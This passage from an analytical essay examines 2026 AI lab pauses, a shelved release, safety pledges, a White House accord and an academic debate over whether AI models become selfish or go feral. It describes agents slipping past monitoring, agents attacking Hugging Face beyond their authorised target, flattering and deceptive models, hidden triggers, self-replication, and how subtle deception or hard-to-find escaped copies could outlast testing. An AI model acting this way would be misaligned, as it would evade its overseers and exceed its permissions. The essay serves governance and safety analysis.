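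OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

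Self-interest explains these pauses fairly well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each could complain to a court, a regulator or a journalist. That gives the company good commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems. The pauses also cost little. A firm that grows by a factor of 1.25 a quarter and loses two weeks of growth ends up 3.4 per cent smaller than it would have been, and one that loses 11 days ends up 2.7 per cent smaller. OpenAI probably lost less, because it kept selling its existing models.

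But OpenAI did stop its own researchers from using its best models, a restriction outsiders couldn't easily have checked. It also could have fixed the September error without stopping all frontier training, since it said it had contained the incident. The pauses are consistent with both wanting to be careful and wanting to look careful. A pause long enough to let a rival overtake OpenAI would distinguish the two motives.

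### GPT-6.1 Astra

Shelving a release is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than pausing it briefly. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI held back one model of the 6.1 generation but still had others to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had announced the previous version on 3 September as the company's most capable model, and that version was already reaching customers. OpenAI then released two other 6.1 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra costs half as much per token as Sol and a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra, and by OpenAI's figures it performs as well as GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks.

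GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions kept it off the market, and customers also dislike that trait, especially businesses that give an agent access to their accounts. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it advertised that people could delegate work to the model with more confidence. It said that on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A successor that strayed from its task would have undermined that claim.

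In April 2025, OpenAI had faced the opposite incentive and released a flattering version of GPT-4o that users liked, despite its testers' doubts. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI follows customers, but they do not prove it, because the later concern was more serious and specific, and by then OpenAI had promised to let bad behaviour stop a release.

A high danger rating alone did not stop OpenAI from selling a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rules require safeguards during development, and that development must halt until the company has specified them. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra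 at this level on 1 September and began selling it two days later. Terra is at the same level, has the same protections, and went to all paying subscribers in October at half the price of its predecessor.

The rule may have affected how OpenAI sold these models, but it did not stop their sale. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up an October release of its top model while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was new and selling. OpenAI's sales then stalled, though the missing model and a disappointing GPT-6.2 may explain that equally well.

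### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals pushed ahead.

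This looks like Winter's dormant rule. In 2023 Anthropic had little to lose by promising to pause, because no model was close to triggering the pause. The promise may also have helped it recruit people who cared about safety. By 2026 keeping the promise had become more likely to cost money, and Anthropic withdrew it. On the self-interested reading, it did so for that reason.

The Price equation gives some support to Kaplan's reason. If A, the more careful firm in the example, stops growing for a quarter while B grows by 1.25, the engagement-tuned share of the industry rises by 3.3 points before any cuts, instead of 1.9. Pausing doesn't make A's own models worse, but it gives B more of the market.

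However, any firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument, and most firms probably believe that. If they all act on it, none of them pauses. The argument also depends on the assumption that a pause influences no one else. If B's managers or the government would have responded to A's pause by slowing down too, the calculation could favor pausing. By making its restraint depend on having a lead, Anthropic accepted that competition limits how far it will hold back alone.

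### The call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for limits that would apply to everyone, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

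Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the plan is an attempt to keep restraint from putting a company at a commercial disadvantage. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a public letter of that name. Supporters of such a letter give up almost nothing until one of them delays a model, so their support is little evidence of what they would do if restraint hurt their business.

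Critics saw a commercial motive in Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that when Anthropic called for everyone to slow down, it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A common limit would preserve the firms' ranking. In the two-firm example, if both firms may grow only by a factor of 1.10 a quarter, the larger one stays larger.

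This explanation works only if Anthropic expected to lose its lead. Like B, a leader that is growing faster than its rivals gives up more than they do under a common limit. Anthropic's growth was slowing, and new models seldom lead for long, so its managers may well have feared being overtaken. But it was still growing by about 47 per cent a quarter, so a limit could also have greatly slowed it.

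Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, because competitors can break it by agreeing to produce less or to release products later. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, advise AI companies on reducing the antitrust risk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption would let companies agree to test for longer, but it might also let them agree to spend less and compete less, and a customer waiting for a better model could not tell which they had done. A limit set by a regulator would bind rivals without giving them a reason to meet in private.

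### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares, seemed to settle how far the company would go on safety. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found in it the claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wanted everyone to approach slowly.

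A month later Anthropic went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model by moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow, and will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities.

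If Anthropic loses six full weeks of growth at 47 per cent a quarter, the delay will leave it about 16 per cent smaller than it would have been. The loss is probably smaller, because customers can still buy the existing models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic is also short of computing power, so chips not used for pretraining could serve paying customers. The company is using the time to make its weights harder to steal, which protects its property as well as the public. It announced the delay 11 days after its share sale, when it was in a very good position to afford one.

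So the delay did override competition, but only modestly, and it came when Anthropic had both a lead and cash. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, four to six times as long as the period his company has set itself. The difference is a rough measure of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

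Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it fits poorly with the usual suspicion that a large company asks for regulation because its small competitors cannot pay for it. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law, which a company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to want. Such a law could still favour a leader over the companies just behind it, and Anthropic has already done some of the work that the law would require.

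Mowshowitz questions how voluntary Anthropic's restraint is. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by pressures outsiders cannot see. He adds that the evaluators have not received everything an employee would, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Self-interest will be a much weaker explanation for the delay if the company extends it after a rival has released a clearly better model, and a stronger one if it starts training on time despite unfinished security work. OpenAI's response is harder to test. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become.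 Unless someone defines those limits, they would not restrict anything OpenAI sells today.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test.

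A common rule ought to be the best way to make restraint last, because it removes the least careful company's advantage. This agreement sets the same terms for every signatory, but a company that ignores them loses only some reputation, and developers that did not sign, including the Chinese ones, have promised nothing. It also does not require anyone to delay or withdraw a model. An audit costs much less than a missed release, so signing was consistent with following competition.

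The companies may have acted out of self-interest, accepting a rule they could write themselves in the hope of avoiding one written by Congress. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The self-interest explanation is probably right for some signatories but less convincing for Anthropic, which asked two months later for a binding law because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public.

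The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October with a 120-day deadline, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

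Meeting those dates will show that the companies have completed the required paperwork. An outsider could tell whether the accord ever overrides competition only by seeing an auditor object to a model that its developer badly wants to sell, and learning what the developer did next. As Mondaq and Crowell & Moring describe it, the accord does not require companies to publish such objections.

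## Whether selection by people keeps AI models from becoming selfish

So far, developers have rarely decided against the market, and then only for a few weeks or months at a time. If competition determines nearly all the other choices, it may matter little that people make them. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues along these lines that the most influential AI agents will be selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have produced docile animals for thousands of years, and that AI models stay domesticated as long as people control their reproduction. Since April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher have been arguing with Boudry about whether that control will last.

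### Why competition might favour selfish models

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, whether or not anyone designs them that way.

He bases the first premise on Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy, adapt and imitate them. Reusing old data or an old design also counts, because he does not require reproduction in the ordinary sense. Agents will spread at different rates because some are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

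Hendrycks points out that car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions for natural selection, but people don't fear them. AI agents differ because they can act on their own and might one day not need people. He adds that anyone who calls natural selection negligible must show that AI will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that they will compete little. A critic doesn't need to show all three. By the breeder's equation, selection changes little if any one factor is near zero, so it would be enough to show that agents hardly differ.

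In his main illustration, one company tells its agents not to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents may obey the law nearly all the time, but they have more options than the first company's. Suppose each company's agent does 1,000 jobs that earn $100 each, and in 20 of them a hidden violation would bring in another $500. The law-abiding agent earns $100,000, and the rival's agent earns $110,000 if it commits all 20 violations. One $10,000 fine would wipe out the difference, so the argument depends on how rarely violations are discovered.

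Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI somewhat less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules its engineers could read. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned by playing against itself, and people cannot read its reasons in the same way. Large language models then gained abilities their developers had neither planned nor expected. These examples show that developers have given up transparency for performance, which makes faults harder to find, but they do not show models acting in their own interest.

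The evidence for the second premise comes from animal behaviour. Lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that puts people out of work can be selfish in this sense, as can one that charms its users until they protest against its removal, and GPT-4o would have been selfish by this definition.

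Such a broad definition of selfishness makes the premise easier to accept and the conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks says that a selfish agent need not seek power or even preserve itself. Elephants evolved to be smaller where they had no predators, and a bee may die for its hive. Yet the danger he describes comes from agents that deceive people, gather resources and resist shutdown. He expects selection to favour such traits because people will more readily switch off an AI that is simple to remove than one built into a company's daily operations. That is probably true, but it also applies to ordinary software that a company relies on, such as an old payroll system.

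### Why Hendrycks sets aside artificial selection

In an appendix, Hendrycks responds to the objection that people decide which AI models survive. He argues that managers have the formal power to choose, but their rivals leave them so little room that most of their choices serve competitiveness and few serve safety. In his view, breeding an AI to be more competitive can easily be called natural selection, and nearly all industrial AI development already works that way. He also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

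His other reasons are practical. A developer that selects against selfishness may get a less competitive model while another developer builds a selfish one. The Price equation separates this selection among firms from the choices within each firm. People may also discover a bad trait only after they have come to depend on the model. He compares this with the internet, which nobody could now shut down and rebuild with better security.

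The pauses and shelved releases of 2026 suggest that managers have some freedom to resist competitive pressure. But even if they had none, market selection would not necessarily make models selfish. A dairy farmer close to bankruptcy has to keep the cows that give the most milk. The market selects his cows through him, yet they remain placid. So even if Hendrycks is right about the managers, he has shown only that commercial success decides which models have descendants. He still has to show which models succeed, and lions and cuckoos are poor evidence for that because no customer chose them.

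### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich also draw on Godfrey-Smith, but they use his idea of "Darwinian spaces". He treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum that populations meet to different degrees. He places each population in an imaginary space according to properties such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes a little, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accidents. Clear cases of natural selection, such as most wild animals, sit in one region. Further out are doubtful cases such as empires, which grow at one another's expense but have no clear births, and most computer viruses, which multiply without varying.

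The table applies their comparison to present AI models.

| Property | Wild animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and mating | Mostly changes that developers make on purpose |
| Size of the changes | Usually small | Small in fine-tuning, often large between generations |
| Inheritance | Almost entirely from parents | Also from rivals and from older models |
| Selection | Nobody has an aim | Developers and users have aims |

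Boudry and Friederich cite a copying error rate of at most about one in ten billion DNA letters in animal and plant cells, after the cell's repairs. A human genome has about three billion letters, so copying it once would add fewer than one error on average. Computers can copy a weights file with no errors. Accidental mutation is therefore unlikely to drive AI evolution, and Hendrycks does not say clearly what would drive it instead.

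They consider the last row the most important because a selector with foresight changes the outcome even when the variation is random. A breeder who relies on chance mutations but keeps the gentlest animal each time will still end up with gentle animals.

### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI qualifies, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers the breeding of poodles and dairy cows. To show that selection makes creatures selfish, he relies on what happens when nobody directs it. Dog owners have many dogs that bite people put down, or at least do not breed from them, so aggression towards people lowers fitness in most breeds. Some breeders have wanted fighting dogs and produced them. In both cases, the outcome depended on what the breeder wanted.

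The criticism is largely right, though calling the problem a slip is a little unfair, because Hendrycks saw the distinction and gave reasons for ignoring it. His whole argument depends on those reasons, and they show that selectors are under pressure but not what that pressure favours.

Boudry and Friederich argue that whether AI models become selfish depends mainly on who controls their reproduction. People decided which systems to develop, approve and release, and they had reasons to reject any that seemed deceitful or power-seeking. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich consider the models domesticated as long as people keep selecting them this way.

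They note that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army may choose the AI that is best at hitting targets, and that model would be fully domesticated and very dangerous. Among dogs, their example is the American Bully XL. They argue only that competition does not automatically make AI models selfish, so models could still have any harmful trait that a selector wants or fails to notice.

### Airliners and reactors

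Competition can still produce results that no single company wants. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the history of two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety.

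Hendrycks accepts that competition can make technologies safer, so the examples of aviation and nuclear power do not refute him by themselves, but they do show what conditions this requires. A plane crash is public and kills the customers, so passengers have good reason to avoid a careless airline. Customers could not have made nuclear reactors safe by choosing among them, because electricity from a careless reactor is the same as electricity from a careful one. Regulators did much of the work of making reactors safe. Boudry and Friederich likewise name regulation and liability, alongside customers' preferences, as the conditions for safety.

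AI is a harder case in two respects. Users of a flattering model may neither notice the harm it does nor suffer it themselves. Engineers also know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose model can fail in as many ways as people can use it.

Boudry and Friederich discuss this breadth of use and the opacity of AI models. They reply that breeders long worked without knowing about genes and occasionally got a poisonous potato, but that neither difficulty creates selection for selfishness. That seems correct, but opacity also makes it easier for unwanted traits to spread unnoticed, as leg problems did in broiler chickens.

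### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. The term covers AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprints. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. This resembles the difference between domesticated and feral animals. According to Stuff, they accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but think an evolving AI might always escape that control.

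Boudry set out his reply in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). The first title refers to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, and gets two brooms when he splits it with an axe.

Both sides of the debate cite Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses among the programs. Over many generations, they evolved parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can make programs selfish even when they have little or no intelligence. But it runs in a closed environment, so it is no evidence that commercial models are becoming selfish.

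They disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs for writing code. It picks one program from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests whether the new version works better. Because the programs also do the rewriting, a gain in coding skill can make the next change better. The April paper places such methods closer to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that human designers wrote the tests, one of which involves fixing real software faults, and that the results largely determine which programs have offspring. His argument is stronger, because people set the standard for selection and can stop the loop, even though it may run faster than breeding on any farm.

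### Whether cleverer models are harder to control

Farmers select animals for milk, fur or meat, none of which helps the animals escape human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive capacity, which reduces the advantage that lets people stay in control. They therefore consider the example of domestic animals falsely reassuring.

Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for decades, and that these computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

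The reply deals with motive, while the objection is mainly about means. A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, so improving it could not have weakened anyone's control. But customers also pay for skill at finding security flaws or working for hours without supervision, which would help an agent get round a restriction. An agent could cause trouble without wanting power, by doing its task in a way nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in a test. However, we cannot infer from greater skill how often agents will do this, and developers can select against it.

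*Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) adds that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk of selfish AI worse, but it gives no measurements. The dispute is unsettled. It would help to know whether more capable models break their limits more often than less capable models that developers have trained equally hard to stay within them.

### Many selectors and later users

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that open models are in something more like an ecosystem than a farm, since users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which variants spread. Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central programme, often without meaning to. He also thinks that many selectors with different tastes make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

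Having many people select models protects against a trait only if they disagree about whether they want it. Suppose 1,000 people fine-tune an open model. Half want it blunter and half want it gentler, and each group shifts it three points its way. The average stays the same and the two groups' models end up six points apart, as Boudry would expect. Now suppose all 1,000 also want a model that finishes long jobs without stopping to ask permission, and each round of fine-tuning shifts it one point that way. After ten rounds, every variant has moved ten points in the same direction.

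The April paper adds that selection continues after release. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour whatever holds attention, and criminals may favour models that evade filters. Boudry accepts this but objects to calling the result "selfish", because a person still wants the trait, as tobacco companies wanted cigarettes to be addictive. He thinks saying that such an AI manipulates people is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. The three authors had asked who was controlling whom when growers bred cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient.

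The two sides thus agree that later users can bring back traits that a developer bred out. The word matters mainly for the remedy. If a person wants the harmful trait, the law can act against that person. If the trait spreads although no one wants it, someone has to notice it before changing what the selectors reward. The July reply discusses neither the many selectors nor the later users.

### What a selector cannot see

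Breeders can select against a trait only if they can see it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in April that models already have some skill at deception, and that hidden triggers can survive ordinary safety measures. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a certain input sets off different behaviour. Boudry complained that they cited no source for this. He thinks that present models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are given. For example, a model given the opening of a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. He adds that laboratories retrain models when they find such behaviour, so the behaviour lowers a model's fitness.

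In their July reply, Müller and colleagues did not defend the remark about triggers. They argued that deception, whatever its source, gives an AI leverage over people, especially if the AI can act on its own. They added that developers can judge complex systems only by outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry granted that they are probably right about judging by behaviour and that it carries some risk, but pointed out that all breeders worked that way until recently.

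The comparison with dogs understates the problem of rare faults in AI models. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 10,000. The test has about a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. A dog that bites one visitor in 100,000 will probably never bite anyone, because it will not meet that many people. Its litter-mates may not share the fault either, whereas every instance of a model does.

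More testing would find a fault that appears at random, but not one that appears only in conditions the testers never reproduce, such as access to a real bank account.

### Whether the deception argument assumes selfishness

An AI that understands how people select models might hide its selfish aims until it is safe to act on them. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that already had selfish aims would do this, so the argument risks being circular. Deception could protect selfishness from selection but could not explain where it came from. In a truly Darwinian account, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking developers to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

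Boudry and Friederich are right that an AI must have aims before it can hide them. But Hendrycks's argument is not quite circular, because his appendix assumes that an agent has some selfish traits and argues that developers would find them hard to remove. The weak step is his claim that competition produces those traits in the first place. Boudry and Friederich also say that their argument rules out blaming natural selection for disasters from deceptive AI, but not the disasters themselves, and they admit this would be small consolation.

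Selection can favour subtle forms of misleading behaviour even when no model has a hidden aim. Suppose a company has 100 versions of a model. Ninety are honest, nine mislead users clumsily, and one misleads them in a way that is hard to spot. Each round of testing removes 90 per cent of the clumsy versions, 10 per cent of the subtle ones and none of the honest ones. On average, two rounds leave 90 honest versions, 0.09 clumsy ones and 0.81 subtle ones. Misleading versions fall from 10 per cent of the total to about 1 per cent, but the subtle kind rises from a tenth of the misleading versions to nine tenths.

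The subtle kind becomes more common than before only if it has some advantage that makes up for the losses. If testers catch a fraction *d* of such versions in each generation, and each survivor leaves *w* times as many copies as an honest version, its share relative to the honest ones grows when

$$(1-d)\,w > 1$$

To outcompete honest versions, misleading ones have to leave at least 11 per cent more copies if testers catch 10 per cent of them, and more than twice as many if testers catch half. Boudry asks for roughly this evidence when he says that deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and that the tendency to deceive would have to be heritable.

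Experiments so far give mixed evidence. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training on an audience's choices usually made messages more deceptive, but the deception seems to have won few of the extra votes. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were 13 per cent more inclined to return to a flattering model. That would be enough for flattery to spread even if testers caught a tenth of such models, provided every stated intention to return led to use. Neither experiment followed a line of models through several generations, and the behaviours involved were flattery and false claims, which are very different from a drive to survive.

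Boudry and his critics often mean different things by selfishness, which makes their disagreement look larger than it is. For Boudry and Friederich, an AI that understands its own situation is selfish if one of its unconditional goals is to continue existing, whatever its designers want. Selection by people need not produce such a goal, but it can produce selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, which requires only behaviour that helps a model spread.

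### What would count as going feral

A domesticated population goes feral when it reproduces again without human control. Control is a matter of degree, and Boudry and Friederich note that most house cats choose their own mates. For an AI model to go feral in the sense that matters here, it would have to make copies that people neither authorise nor control. The copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences, and survive better or worse because of them. Without those further conditions, an escaped model could still do a great deal of damage, but it would resemble most computer viruses, which spread but do not evolve.

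Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which models broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They say this is not yet a consequence of evolution but makes uncontrolled evolution possible. In these experiments, the models gained the ability to copy themselves through training, not through evolution in a population.

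The reply came out on 2 July, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's next essay, *What Does AI Want?*, took the attack as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incidents of 2026 do show that agents can get past the limits people set and reach systems they have no permission to use. But OpenAI could still stop its agents, pause their training and decide when to resume, and there is no public sign that copies went on reproducing elsewhere with inherited differences. An escaped bull becomes part of a feral population only if it stays out and breeds. The incidents matter because an AI would need the same kind of access to start copying itself outside anyone's control.

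Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. He also accepts the April paper's warning that attempts to eradicate it could make it hardier, much as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies are running on other people's machines, and 1,000 of them are harder to find. Every month a clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and 90 per cent of the harder-to-find ones, and the survivors then multiply fiftyfold. The number of ordinary copies halves every month while the number of harder-to-find copies grows fivefold, so after five months there are about 31,000 ordinary copies and 3.1 million harder-to-find ones. At that rate of growth, a clean-up has to remove more than 98 per cent of even the best-hidden copies to shrink the population.

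Boudry does not expect feral AI to cause a catastrophe. He argues that hackers and security companies have fought for decades without either side winning for good, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have domesticated AI to hunt the feral kind. In a footnote he allows one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, and attributes it to humans being cleverer than their prey. His opponents worry that AI could have the same advantage over people. He answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people, which is reasonable if the domesticated models are at least as capable and people still control them.

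A reader of the same essay made a point that supports his view. Feral dogs still wag their tails and lick people because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. A feral AI would likewise start with the effects of its developer's training and lose them only as fast as selection or later changes removed them. Fine-tuning can change a model much faster than breeding changes a dog, so these effects may not last long.

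### How much certainty to wait for

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could bring down human society, Müller and colleagues want governments to act now. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He cites the opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning coal and gas, and the countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused more of them.

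Boudry's examples are fair criticism of a general rule, but they apply less well to this proposal. He himself mentions that the jurist Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle, makes an exception for irreversible catastrophes. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would also burden very few people, since almost nobody needs such agents in the wild, and Boudry supports it.

A question remains about how far control should go. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works, the researchers recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. Taken literally, this would end open weights, whereas the narrower ban would let Boudry's many breeders continue.

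### Measurable thresholds

Neither side says how a regulator would recognise an AI system that is turning from a product into a population. In a letter published eight days after the July reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties of a system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass to later versions;
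- whether something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or a system that rewrites itself;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market success or evasion select among the variants;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or the workings of an institution.

They think the question to ask about a system is whether it can become a lineage. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, like a breeder's studbook, for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Conditions for release would include that the system cannot rent cloud computers without a person involved, that the developer can revoke its variants, and that shutdown tests are decided in advance.

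The list of five properties directs attention to the right facts but does not yet set thresholds. An ordinary chat assistant already has most of the properties to some degree. Its operator's software may start more instances when demand rises, fine-tuning produces variants, the market selects among them, and the assistant may be able to browse the web. It lacks a closed loop in which changes pass to new copies without a person approving either the changes or the copies. The properties also matter much more together than apart, so adding up a score could mislead. For example, a system with four of them but no means of copying itself cannot evolve on its own.

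Rana and Singh give no numbers, but by the definition of fitness, the relevant one would be the average number of further unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If the average is 0.8, one escaped copy leads to an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, including itself, and the line dies out. If it is 1.1, the expected number of copies in the fiftieth generation is about 117. Testers could estimate this average by letting an agent try to spread through a closed network with realistic defences. The result would hold only for that network and that agent, so they would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

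The proposed conditions also cover only developers who apply for a release and accept the rules. The developer of an open model could not revoke variants, as the conditions require, and a person who wanted a feral AI would not keep lineage records.
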